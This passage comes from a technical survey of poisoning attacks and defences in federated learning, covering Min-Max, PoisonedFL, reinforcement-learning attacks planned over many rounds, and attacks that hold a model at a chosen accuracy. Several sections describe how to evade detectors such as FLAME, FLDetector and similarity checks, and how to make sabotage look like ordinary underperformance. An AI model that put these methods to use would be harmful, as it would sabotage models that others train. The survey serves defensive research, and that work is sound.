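Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give several reasons why Fang and colleagues' attacks are weak. They say that the halving search against Krum stops too early, and that the attack uses the inverse sign as its direction on every dataset, even where another direction is far better. They add that Fang and colleagues offer only a heuristic for the trimmed mean and the median.

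The first two points are right, but the third is unfair, because Fang's attack solves its own one-round problem exactly when the attacker has full knowledge. Under the trimmed mean, the new attack cannot shift the parameters much farther than Fang's. Yet on CIFAR10 with AlexNet it lowered accuracy by 45.8 percentage points, against 15.8 for Fang's. The direction of the shift probably accounts for most of this gap, since LIE, which also uses the standard deviation as its direction, lowered accuracy by 22.8 points with much smaller steps.

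That explanation fails on MNIST, where the new attack also used the inverse sign. Both attacks should place the malicious values beyond the honest ones and produce almost the same trimmed mean. But the reported losses were 11.0 points for the new attack and 1.8 for Fang's. Neither the search nor the direction can explain this difference, so it may come from how Shejwalkar and Houmansadr implemented one of the attacks.

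Fang and colleagues had tested their attack mostly on artificially uneven data, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr accept that it is effective on such data. When they made MNIST and Purchase uneven in the same way, every attack became stronger, but their own remained the strongest.

### Several local epochs

In these experiments, each client computed one gradient per round. Clients in real systems usually pass over their data several times before sending an update. In *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained clients for five epochs, or passes over the data, and found that Min-Max then did little harm on Purchase and EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, even when the server used the plain mean.

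They explain this by rewriting the attack. With the inverse unit vector as the direction, the malicious update is

$$\Delta' = \bar\Delta - \gamma\frac{\bar\Delta}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert} = -\lambda\,\bar\Delta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}-1 .$$

Min-Max therefore uses an old attack, sending the honest average with its sign reversed, but scales it by a factor $\lambda$ that changes from round to round. On the Purchase dataset, $\lambda$ ranged from −1 to 2. At −1, the malicious clients send the honest average itself and do no harm.

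If 20% of the clients are malicious, the mean of all updates is $(0.8-0.2\lambda)\,\bar\Delta$. At $\lambda=2$, the model therefore still moves in the right direction, at 40% of its normal speed. Training goes backwards only when $\lambda$ exceeds 4, which requires $\gamma$ to be more than five times the length of the honest average. Since $\gamma$ is roughly the distance of honest updates from their average, Min-Max can reverse training under the mean only when the honest updates are widely spread relative to the length of their average. Single gradients from small batches are noisy enough for that, but five epochs of training on similar data average out much of the noise and make the average update longer.

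Choosing the factor $\lambda$ by hand made the attack damaging again. After 100 rounds on Purchase under the mean, accuracy was 85% without an attack, 62% at $\lambda=3$, 18% at $\lambda=4$ and below 1% at $\lambda=5$. The robust rules also failed on CIFAR10 at $\lambda=5$, where accuracy was 11% with the trimmed mean and 10% with Multi-Krum. Min-Max was therefore weak in these tests because it was too conservative, and its weakness is little evidence that the rules are safe.

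Other results limit how far the finding extends. *FedRDF* (2024) adopted Min-Max with the same direction because it lowered accuracy more than the alternatives. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 with five local epochs and 1,000 clients, a tenth of them selected per round. Min-Max reduced the model to random guessing under Multi-Krum, and Min-Sum did the same under the mean. On MNIST, with two local epochs, neither attack pushed the error above 6% under any of 13 rules. The number of epochs is not decisive by itself. Zheng and colleagues also tested only one direction on two datasets. When clients hold different kinds of data, longer local training may make their updates differ more, which would allow Min-Max a larger perturbation.

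In Zheng and colleagues' own defence, clients review one another's updates. In each round, the server sends the updates to randomly chosen reviewers, who measure the loss that each one produces on their own data, rank the updates and estimate how many are malicious. The server then removes the worst by majority vote. Under the reversed average with $\lambda=5$, this kept accuracy at 83% on Purchase and 85% on CIFAR10. Unlike Fang and colleagues' rejection by loss, the defence requires no validation data on the server. But it lets clients see one another's individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

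### Divide-and-conquer aggregation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr drew a lesson for defenders from their attacks: checking distances or trimming single parameters is not enough. Honest updates are scattered in all directions, while malicious ones deviate together in one. Their defence, **divide-and-conquer** (DnC), looks for that shared direction:

1. The server picks a random subset of the model's parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, and keeps only those components of each update.
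2. It subtracts the average and finds the direction $v$ in which the updates vary most, the top singular vector of the centred data.
3. It gives each update the score $\langle \Delta_i-\mu,\,v\rangle^2$, where $\mu$ is the average, and removes the updates with the highest scores.
4. It may repeat this with other random subsets. It then averages the updates that survived every time.

The server uses a random subset because finding $v$ for millions of parameters would take too much computation. The randomness also prevents the attacker from knowing exactly which parameters the server will examine. In the experiments, however, the server used only one subset per round and, on the IID datasets, removed exactly as many updates as there were malicious clients.

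The supporting theorem assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the updates is malicious and that neither the honest nor the malicious group has a standard deviation above $\sigma$ in any direction. Projection on $v$ separates the groups if their averages are at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ apart, which is about $5.5\sigma$ with 20% malicious clients. A Min-Max update is much farther away. If honest updates vary equally in 10,000 directions, each lies about $100\sigma$ from the average, and Min-Max goes to a similar distance along a single line. The malicious update therefore looks normal when measured by distance, but along $v$ it lies about a hundred times as far from the average as a typical honest update. However, the theorem describes whole distributions, and a server may have only 50 updates from which to estimate $v$.

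To test DnC fairly, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used their own framework to build an attack on it. The attacker sees the honest updates, knows everything about DnC except the random subset, and searches for the largest $\gamma$ at which DnC keeps all the malicious updates. On CIFAR10 with AlexNet, this attack reduced accuracy by 6.1 points, more than any other they tried on DnC. The best earlier rule, Multi-Krum, lost 36.8 points under the attack that damaged it most. With VGG11, the corresponding losses were 6.3 and 32.5 points. The malicious updates that DnC failed to remove were so close to the honest ones that they had little effect.

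DnC had less room to improve on earlier defences on the easier datasets. The introduction reports that DnC cut the largest loss from 11.6 points to 1.8 on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST, but AFA had already limited it to 3.4 and 2.5. The adapted attack also keeps the framework's restrictions, so its malicious updates are identical and follow one of three directions. DnC works best against such updates because it filters by searching for one shared direction.

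DnC fails on non-IID data if the attacker can see the honest updates. On FEMNIST, where honest updates do not point in a common direction, such an attacker used Min-Sum to cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. When the attacker could not see them, the worst attack left accuracy at 73.9%, still better than the roughly 61% that Krum and the trimmed mean kept in their worst cases. Resampling, which makes updates from uneven data more alike before the server combines them, made DnC much weaker.

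### Aggregation weights that the server learns

DnC and Multi-Krum either keep an update or discard it, and count all the survivors equally. With non-IID data, this can leave some classes underrepresented. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server learn how much each client should count. Their method, FedLAW, solves

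$$\min_{a}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,L_i(w),$$

where $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $a_i$ its weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and at most a set number may be above zero. With the tightest possible cap, the server can only exclude a fixed number of clients and weight the rest equally, so ordinary filtering is a special case.

The defender's problem is now nested too, but both levels minimise the same quantity, so they do not conflict as the attacker's do. FedLAW replaces the inner minimisation with a single gradient step. The server computes a provisional model with the current weights and sends it to the clients, who return their losses and gradients at that model. The server then shifts weight towards clients whose updates reduce the combined loss, and takes the real step. This requires two exchanges per round, though Parsa and colleagues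 report that faster learning can make up for the second.

They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR10 with 200 clients, unevenly distributed data and up to 40% malicious clients. On the less uneven CIFAR10 data, with 40% of the clients flipping labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best alternative. When the malicious clients reversed their gradients on the more uneven data, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%. Against LIE, it only matched the strongest of the other rules. Bulyan's guarantee holds only when less than a quarter of the clients are malicious, so 40% is well outside its intended range.

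The main experiments do not include Min-Max, Min-Sum or an attack designed for FedLAW. An attack designed for FedLAW would have the server's choice of weights as its lower-level problem and could try to influence that choice through the losses that malicious clients report. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate robustness result for false losses, but only a tailored attack can test the constants in such proofs. FedLAW's objective also favours clients with low losses, so an honest client with difficult data may lose influence, within the limits the cap allows.

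### Newer clipping and filtering rules

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, applied the same formulation to four defences that had withstood the 2021 attacks:

- **FLAME** shortens long updates to the median length and then keeps the largest group of updates with similar directions.
- **MDAM** has clients send running averages of their gradients and picks the most compact set of them.
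- **FLDetector** predicts each client's next update from past rounds and removes clients that keep deviating from the prediction.
- **Centered clipping** limits the length of every update. In the form that Yang and colleagues give, it is the same as norm bounding.

For each defence, the constraint keeps the malicious update within the defence's limits, leaving one coefficient to find. Against the first three defences, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors instead of lowering overall accuracy. The search then runs in the opposite direction, starting with a harmful update and moving it towards the honest average only as far as necessary.

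The tests used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10 and FEMNIST. Against FLAME, with 20% malicious clients and an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates, the backdoor worked on 74%, 63% and 86% of attempts on the three datasets. An earlier attack that divides its trigger among several clients succeeded on 19%, 27% and 43%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Under the same conditions, the backdoor worked on 73% to 100% of attempts against FLDetector. On Fashion-MNIST, MDAM blocked the backdoor completely when up to 10% of the clients were malicious, but not at 20%.

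Clipping had a different weakness, because its length limit has to suit the length of honest updates, which varies with the model and the stage of training. With a limit of 10 and 10% malicious clients, the untargeted attack reduced CIFAR10 accuracy from 66% to 14% even when the attacker could not see the honest updates. With a limit of 0.1, Fashion-MNIST accuracy fell by at most a few points in most tests, but the CIFAR10 model stayed near 12% without any attack because the limit also made honest updates too small to train it.

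Zhao and colleagues returned to untargeted attacks and compared 13 rules. Their attack chooses updates near the edge of what a rule accepts and then changes their direction. It raised DnC's error to 49% on MNIST, 43% on Fashion-MNIST and 85% on CIFAR10, so DnC's success against an attack adapted to it did not extend to this one. FLAME did far better, with errors of 2%, 11% and 18%. RoseAgg, a 2024 rule that reduces the influence of suspiciously similar updates, also did far better than DnC. However, an older attack that alters only a few parameters raised FLAME's CIFAR10 error to 77%. Together with the backdoor results, this suggests that a rule's performance against one kind of attack is a poor predictor of its performance against another.

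*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) moved further from the 2021 formula. The attacker runs a coordinating server that generates many candidate updates, tests them against a simulation of the real server's defence and keeps those that best avoid detection. Updates score higher for getting malicious clients accepted and honest ones flagged, but the score does not directly measure damage. With 10% malicious clients, the attack still cut accuracy under MUD-HoG, a defence based on clients' past gradients, from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR10. Above 30%, none of the tested defences, including Krum and the trimmed mean, detected the attack.

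Shaaban and colleagues also propose a detector and a way to repair the model from stored updates, using at most a twentieth of the resources needed for retraining. They report that the two together restored accuracy to over 90%. The detector predicts each client's update from that client's history and flags large deviations. FLDetector works on the same principle, and Yang and colleagues had already evaded it with an attack that wasn't tailored to it.

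## Attacks planned over many training rounds

In the attacks of Fang and colleagues and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the attacker looks for the update that does the most harm in the current round. But training lasts for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and after each one the honest clients partly repair the damaged model. An attacker who plans ahead would choose damage that honest training repairs slowly, and would avoid undoing earlier damage.

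A model with two parameters shows both effects. Suppose the loss is $2.5u^2 + 0.05v^2$, which is lowest when both parameters are 0. In each round, honest training halves $u$ but shrinks $v$ by only 1%, because the loss is steep in $u$ and nearly flat in $v$. The attacker then adds 1 to one of the parameters. At the optimum, adding 1 to $u$ raises the loss by 2.5 and adding 1 to $v$ raises it by only 0.05, so an attacker who looks one round ahead pushes $u$ every time. But $u$ never gets past 2, and the loss never gets past 10. An attacker who keeps pushing $v$ has done more damage from the 16th round on, and $v$ eventually approaches 100, where the loss is 500. The pushes must all go in the same direction, because $v$ would never be more than 1 away from its optimum if the attacker alternated between adding and subtracting 1.

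### The sequential problem

Planning across rounds means choosing a policy $\pi$, a rule that tells the malicious clients what to send for each state of the global model. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(w_T)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, A\bigl(\pi(w_t),\,\Delta_{f+1}(w_t),\dots,\Delta_n(w_t)\bigr),$$

where $\pi(w_t)$ stands for all $f$ malicious updates and $F(w_T)$ is the loss of the final model. The expectation averages over the random selection of clients and training examples. The aggregation rule is now only one part of the lower level. The honest updates depend on $w_t$, so each malicious update also changes what the honest clients send in every later round. A single-round attack is the special case $T=1$.

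In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (NeurIPS 2022), Li, Sun and Zheng modelled an attack over many rounds as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. The state is the global model and the set of malicious clients the server has selected. The reward is the rise in loss between one round with a malicious client and the next such round, so any reduction in loss by honest clients in between lowers the reward. The rewards sum to the total rise in loss over training.

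### Learning an attack in a simulator

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. It needs many trials, but a malicious client can act only when the server selects it, and a real training run happens once. Li and colleagues therefore have the attacker build a simulated federation and practise there while the real training is under way:

1. **Learning the data.** The malicious clients behave honestly at first. From the change between two global models they estimate the average gradient, then search for artificial images whose gradient points the same way. A small network, trained on the clients' own images with added noise, cleans up the results.
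2. **Learning the policy.** The attacker simulates honest clients that draw their data from these images and its own, and trains a policy against them. A server typically waits between one and ten minutes for its clients in each round, which leaves time for many simulated rounds.
3. **Attacking.** Each selected malicious client follows the latest version of the policy.

For a large network, a policy that chose every parameter of every update would be too large to learn. The attacker instead starts from the current model and takes several steps that raise the loss on its simulated data, with a penalty for deviating from the direction of honest training. The policy sets only the number of steps, the strength of the penalty and the length of the final update. Its inputs are the last hidden layer of the network and the number of malicious clients selected. The resulting attack is at best optimal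 among the updates these three settings can produce, but unlike the attacks with a fixed direction, it can change all three during training.

The attacker must know the aggregation rule, the server's learning rate, the number of clients, the share selected per round and the number of rounds, but it does not see honest data or updates. The main test on MNIST had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server selected ten per round for 1,000 rounds, and the attack began in round 100. Under Krum, accuracy soon fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Under a stronger rule, which clips long updates before taking the median, accuracy fell to around 50% on average. Fang and colleagues' attack did less damage in both cases, even though it had access to the honest updates.

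One episode under the clipped median shows the value of planning. Around round 200, five of the ten selected clients happened to be malicious, and accuracy fell sharply under every attack tested. It recovered quickly under the single-round attacks but stayed low under the learned policy. With these settings, at least half of the selected clients are malicious in about one round in 40, so an attacker gains a lot by making the damage from those rounds last.

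The learned attack still worked with eight malicious clients, but with seven no attack did significant harm. Learning the honest clients' data helped less than one might expect. In one comparison, the model's accuracy stayed below 10% when the attacker learned that data and rose gradually to 20% when the attacker used only its own 200 images. Training was also unstable, and results varied considerably between random seeds at two of the three levels of data unevenness Li and colleagues discuss.

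They also bound the cost of practising on imperfect data. Let $H$ be the number of attack rounds, $\varepsilon$ the honest share of clients, and $\delta$ the greatest distance between the simulated data distribution and that of any honest client. The best policy for the simulator falls short of the best policy for the real system by at most

$$2H\varepsilon\delta\,\bigl[(L+L_v)L_z\eta + 2L\bigr],$$

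where $L$, $L_v$ and $L_z$ limit how fast the loss, the expected future reward and the gradient can change. Li and colleagues conclude that the shortfall grows only with $\sqrt H$ if the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks with $1/\sqrt H$. But the last term does not contain $\eta$, so the bound as printed grows in proportion to $H$. The proof also assumes plain averaging, a strongly convex loss and the participation of every client in every round, so it does not apply to the tests.

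As a defence, Li and colleagues suggest that the server vary its aggregation rule or the share of clients it selects during training to make the simulator less accurate, but they did not test this. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* uses the same attack approach to plant backdoors. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds meta-learning, which Li and colleagues had proposed for carrying a policy over to new training tasks.

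### How often attacks cancel themselves

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured how consistently two earlier attacks push each parameter in the same direction from round to round. (Yueqi Xie is not the Xie of *Fall of Empires*.) They counted the share of parameters that a malicious client pushes in the opposite direction from the round before, which would be 50% if the pushes were random. They used MNIST and trimmed-mean aggregation.

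For Fang and colleagues' attack, the share was about 10% during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. It then rose quickly, exceeding 40% in about the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered. For MPAF, an attack in which fake clients drag the global model towards a random one, the share was always above 35%.

Fang and colleagues' attack pushes each parameter against the current direction of training, which probably explains the rise. Early in training, most parameters keep moving the same way for many rounds. Near a minimum, their movement is mostly noise, so the attack's pushes are nearly random too. The measure treats all parameters alike, so it could exaggerate the cancellation if the reversals occur mainly where the pushes are tiny.

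### PoisonedFL: one direction for the whole of training

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues propose, picks a random direction at the start and never changes it. The direction is a vector $s$ that contains $+1$ or $-1$ for each parameter. If $g_t$ is the server's aggregate in round $t$, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max\;\Bigl\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Bigr\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Bigr)=s .$$

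This upper level relies on the observation that moving a network's weights far enough in a random direction makes its predictions no better than random guesses, so it doesn't include a loss or error rate.

The attacker cannot solve the problem during training, because it does not know the later updates. Xie and colleagues replace it with a separate problem for each round, in which the attacker makes $g_t$ as long as possible while giving it the signs $s$. These problems are not equivalent to the original, because they ignore how the attack in one round changes the honest updates in later rounds. The attacker also cannot control every sign of the aggregate, so it gives its own updates the signs $s$ and hopes that the aggregate will have the same signs. In one example from Xie and colleagues, over 90% of the parameters had moved in the chosen direction by the end of training.

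That leaves the size of the push on each parameter, which the attacker works out from the global models it receives:

- **Relative sizes.** The difference between the last two global models is the previous aggregate. The attacker rescales its own previous update to the same length, subtracts it and takes the absolute value of what remains as an estimate of how far honest clients move each parameter. It then spreads its push over the parameters in the same proportions. This is crude, since it treats the malicious contribution as being as long as the whole aggregate.
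- **Overall length.** The malicious update is $c$ times as long as the previous aggregate, with $c=8$ at the start. The attacker regularly checks how many parameters have moved in direction $s$ over the last 50 rounds. If the number could easily be due to chance, the server has probably been discarding the malicious updates, and the attacker multiplies $c$ by 0.7, though it never goes below 0.5.

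The check uses a significance level of 1%. For a network with a million parameters, a match of 50.12% is enough to pass, so the attacker shortens its updates only when they have had almost no detectable effect.

PoisonedFL uses only the global models that the server sends to every selected client. The attacker needs no access to honest clients' updates, no real data and no knowledge of the aggregation rule. The attacker also doesn't have to take over real phones, because a laptop can simulate many phones that join as fake clients.

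### Results against eight defences

The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10, Purchase and FEMNIST, with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. The server selected a tenth of the clients each round. The table shows error rates in per cent without an attack, under the strongest of seven earlier attacks, and under PoisonedFL. Five of the seven earlier attacks had access to all the honest updates. FLTrust trains a model on the server's own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble that model's.

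| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2 / 7 / 75 | 35 / 45 / 90 | 11 / 17 / 74 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 / 11 / 89 | 35 / 68 / 90 | 8 / 70 / 54 |
| Norm bounding | 2 / 31 / 90 | 35 / 90 / 90 | 8 / 26 / 71 |
| FLTrust | 3 / 13 / 89 | 35 / 47 / 89 | 21 / 65 / 67 |
| FLAME | 3 / 4 / 89 | 38 / 43 / 80 | 12 / 22 / 28 |

Across the eight defences and five datasets, PoisonedFL did more damage than the strongest earlier attack in 32 of 40 cases and less in two. Its weakest result was against FLAME on Purchase, where it added 16 points. On CIFAR10, it could break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME with 5% as many fake clients as honest ones. Raising the share of clients selected per round from 1% to 100% made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST.

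Norm bounding limits how far a malicious client can push the model in one round, but many small pushes add up if they are consistently in the same direction. FLDetector has a different weakness. It flags clients with unpredictable updates, and PoisonedFL's updates are unusually regular. When FLDetector used the plain median as its aggregation rule, the final model did no better than random guessing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10.

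Xie and colleagues also fixed the length of the malicious updates at an enormous value. This worked about as well as shortening them gradually against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much less well against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which remove whole updates. Gradual shortening therefore matters mainly against defences that remove whole updates.

They then asked whether single-round attackers could make up for missing information by reconstructing honest clients' data, as Li and colleagues' attacker does. They rebuilt MNIST images from the global models of 40 clean rounds, and the images were good enough to train a classifier with 10% error. But the images did not help Fang and colleagues' attack against median aggregation. The error stayed at 4.7%, the same as without an attack, whereas it rose to 8.4% when the attacker saw the real updates.

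### Defences against a fixed direction

A client that always pushes the model in the same direction should be easy to recognise, and Xie and colleagues tried three defences built on such clues. The first counts how many signs in each client's update change from round to round, splits the clients into two groups by this count and removes the group with fewer changes. It detected the original attack. But when the attacker reversed a random 8% of the signs in each round and made those entries of the update tiny, the defence found no fake clients and the CIFAR10 model still failed. Xie and colleagues did not try averaging each client's signs over many rounds, which might work better because every parameter would still show its original sign 92% of the time.

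Another defence looks for clients whose updates are nearly identical, since all fake clients send the same vector. Adding random noise slightly longer than the update evaded this defence, and the error was still about 90%. The last defence limits the total change between the initial and final models by shortening it to a preset length. This lowered the error somewhat, but the model had still moved in a useless direction.

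Xie and colleagues think their attack is much harder to carry out when the clients are a few verified institutions, such as banks or hospitals. Checking who joins would then be a better defence than any of the three filters.

### Aiming for a chosen accuracy

A model that guesses at random will soon be taken out of service, so an attacker who wants the damage to last may prefer a small drop in accuracy that looks like ordinary underperformance. A company might do this, for instance, to make a competitor's product slightly worse than its own. The upper-level objective is then to minimise the distance between the final accuracy and a target $\tau$. Repair by honest clients is still the main obstacle, because the attacker has to hold the model at $\tau$ while they try to improve it.

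The flexible attack of *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, which fine-tunes a predicted honest model until it is inaccurate, can also aim for a chosen accuracy. The attacker gets the prediction $\hat w_{t+1}$ by extending the trend of past global models, with more weight on recent rounds, and stops the fine-tuning when accuracy on the malicious clients' own data falls to $\tau$. Call the result $w^\circ$. Under the mean, the malicious clients can steer the server to it by sending

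$$\Delta' = \bar\Delta_{\text{mal}} + \frac{n}{\eta f}\,\bigl(w^\circ - \hat w_{t+1}\bigr),$$

where $\bar\Delta_{\text{mal}}$ is the average update they would have sent honestly. If the prediction is right, the next global model is exactly $w^\circ$. This replaces the model afresh in every round and does not plan a path, but it uses the history of training to anticipate what the honest clients will do.

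The tests used CIFAR10 with 20% malicious clients, nine aggregation rules and target accuracy losses of 2.5, 5 and 10 points. In 22 of the 27 combinations of rule and target, the actual loss was within one point of the target. With mean aggregation, the average miss was at most 0.43 points. The largest misses came with the 10-point target, at 2.2 points for median aggregation and 3.3 for divide-and-conquer. The untargeted version was also weak against divide-and-conquer, removing less than a tenth of the model's accuracy on CIFAR10. Random client selection weakened the untargeted version and the other attacks in that comparison. The paper does not propose a defence.

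### Sliding-mode control

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, object that the flexible attack is not guaranteed to converge to its target. They borrow a method from control engineering, where a controller brings a machine to a set point despite unpredictable disturbances. Here the machine is the global model $w$, and the set point is a reference model $\tilde w$ with the desired accuracy. The attacker can get this reference model by stopping training early.

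Let $e=\tilde w-w$ be the remaining error, and let a dot mark a rate of change over time. The attacker wants the error to obey $\dot e = -ke - C$, because it then approaches $-C/k$ exponentially, at a speed set by $k$. With $C=0$ the model ends at $\tilde w$. The variable

$$s=\int(\dot e+ke+C)\,dt + C_1$$

records how far the system has strayed from this behaviour, starting from a constant $C_1$. The malicious clients change their models $w'$ at the rate

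$$u=\Bigl(\frac{\partial A}{\partial w'}\Bigr)^{-1}\bigl[\,ke+\rho\,\operatorname{sign}(s)-\Theta+C\,\bigr],$$

where $\Theta$ is the movement that the other clients cause and $\rho$ is a positive constant. Substituting this into the definition of $s$ leaves $\dot s=-\rho\,\operatorname{sign}(s)$. So $s$ shrinks at a constant speed, reaches zero after a time $|C_1|/\rho$ and stays there. This is the guarantee of Pan and colleagues' theorem, together with the exponential approach of $e$ to $-C/k$.

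The attacker does not see the honest updates and so can only estimate $\Theta$. Because of the term with $\rho$, $s$ still reaches zero if the estimate is off by less than $\rho$ in every parameter.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. The theorem requires the derivative of the aggregation rule with respect to the malicious model to be continuous, and it must also be nonzero because the formula divides by it. The median's derivative jumps and is often zero, and Krum's output jumps. Of the nine rules tested, only the plain mean clearly satisfies both conditions. When the attacker cannot compute the derivative, Pan and colleagues estimate it from successive global models, but this does not remove the jumps. The theorem also treats time as continuous, while training happens in separate rounds.

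The guarantee covers the model's parameters, not its accuracy. If $C=0$, the model approaches a reference whose accuracy the attacker has measured. For other targets, Pan and colleagues keep the same reference and change $C$, which shifts the final model away from it. The theorem gives the size of this shift but not the resulting accuracy, so the attacker must find a suitable $C$ by trial and error.

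In practice, the method was accurate even in settings far outside the theorem's conditions. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR10 when the target was 50% and 10% of the 50 clients were malicious.

| Rule | No attack | Flexible attack | Sliding-mode attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.6% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| Median | 64.2% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.3% | 53.2% | 50.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 66.9% | 62.5% | 50.5% |
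| Bulyan | 66.1% | 59.0% | 49.8% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 66.7% | 52.4% | 51.5% |

The flexible attack did much worse in Pan and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. It missed by 7.7 points even under mean aggregation, where the share of malicious clients should matter little if the prediction is good. Pan and colleagues used a different network, and the trend of past models may have been harder to extend. Their claim to be up to 5,226 times as precise as the flexible attack is not very informative, because the ratio divides by their own attack's error, which was close to zero in some tests.

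The sliding-mode attack was not always so precise. On MNIST with median aggregation, the target accuracy was 80%, but the model's accuracy was 69.7%. Pan and colleagues suggest that there were too few malicious clients to move the median, which is consistent with the zero derivative. They leave defences to future work.

### Control when clients send rankings

Some systems restrict what a client can send, to prevent such attacks. In federated rank learning, the network's weights are random and fixed, and training only selects which connections to keep. Each client ranks the connections by importance, the server adds up the ranks, and the top half of the connections form the network. A malicious client cannot scale up its update, because every ranking uses each rank exactly once.

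*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can still choose the global model's accuracy. The attacker waits until the model first reaches the target accuracy $\tau$ and saves the ranking from that round, replacing it if a later round comes closer to $\tau$. It then tries to make the server keep selecting the same connections. In bilevel form, the upper level minimises the number of connections that differ between the saved and new selections, and the lower level is the server's vote. Both levels are discrete, so there is no hypergradient, and the attacker constructs the malicious ranking directly.

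The attackers first estimate which connections the honest clients would add to the selection or drop from it, and rank these to offset the honest votes. Then they reverse the order on each side of the cut-off. Suppose a client ranks six connections $a, b, c, d, e, f$ from least to most important, with scores from 0 to 5, and the server keeps the top three. In an honest ranking, $c$ and $d$ are the closest to changing places, because they are one point apart on opposite sides of the cut-off. The reversed order is $c, b, a, f, e, d$, so $c$ scores 0 and $d$ scores 5. Honest clients then need many more votes to swap them.

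The attacker controls 20% of the clients and does not see the honest rankings. Across seven datasets and nine robust aggregation rules, the final accuracy differed from the target by 0.224% on average, while a competing attack's error was up to 17 times as large. The attack freezes the model at a point that training reached by itself, so learning appears to have levelled off, and watching for sudden drops in accuracy would not reveal the attack. A server might notice that the selection had stopped changing while honest clients kept voting for the same improvements.

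### Malicious clients that do not coordinate

In all these attacks, one attacker directs the malicious clients. In Li and colleagues' attack, these clients even tell one another in each round how many of them the server has selected. In XFED (2026), the malicious clients do not coordinate, so the joint choice of $f$ updates splits into $f$ separate problems, in which each client has to guess what the others will send.

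How much this weakens the attack depends on what the clients would have shared. PoisonedFL requires them to agree only on the direction $s$, once, before training starts. Each client can work out everything else from the global models. If 240 fake clients each drew their own direction, most of their pushes would cancel. With mean aggregation, the lasting push on a typical parameter would be about $1/\sqrt{240}$, or one fifteenth, of the coordinated push.

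Clients can avoid this loss without communicating if they derive the direction from something they all see. For instance, their software could instruct each of them to push against the total movement of the global model since an agreed round. Their updates would then be nearly identical, and a server could not tell them from those of a coordinated group.

Malicious clients can shift Krum's result less if their updates differ. In the idealised case used earlier, a coordinated group sending near-copies can reach $1.28r$ from the honest average. If the clients instead push in unrelated directions, the limit falls to $r$, the distance of the honest updates themselves. Krum would still select a malicious update just inside that limit, but it could select a different client's update in each round, and the pushes would largely cancel again. However, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar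 clients, such as RoseAgg or the search for near-identical updates that Xie and colleagues tried, would find nothing.

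## Tests at realistic scale and across benchmarks

Published tests give very different results on how dangerous poisoning is. PoisonedFL reduced models to random guessing under most of the defences it was tested against, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, concluded that clipping long updates is enough to protect a network of phones. Both results can be right, because the experiments covered different federations. A sixth of the clients were fake in the PoisonedFL tests, while Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most one malicious client in 1,000 realistic.

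### What an evaluation has to fix

An attack's reported impact is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and network, the number of clients, the share of clients the server selects per round, the share that is malicious, how the data is split, what the attacker knows, the aggregation rule and how accuracy is measured. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, which is hard to poison and therefore a weak test of a defence. About 40% relied on simple attacks such as label flipping. The paper also warns against training algorithms that converge slowly. When clients send one gradient per round instead of training for several epochs, the model makes less progress each round, so the attacker has more rounds in which to act.

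How accuracy is reported matters just as much. If a model reaches 80% in round 400 and then collapses to 10% by round 500, reporting the last round shows a loss of 70 points, while reporting the best round shows no damage. The best round is the fairer choice if the server tests the model after every round and can go back to an earlier version, but otherwise reporting it hides the damage from the attack.

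The plausible share of malicious clients also depends on the total number of clients. One person might control two of ten hospitals, but is unlikely to control a fifth of a billion phones. Even so, Khan and colleagues kept the malicious share at 20% in their tests to make the results comparable with earlier ones.

### How often the server selects a malicious client

If a fraction $p$ of a very large population is malicious and the server selects $n$ clients at random, a round contains at least one malicious client with probability

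$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With 50 clients per round, this gives:

| Malicious share | Average number per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 in 5 |
| 20% | 10 | practically all |

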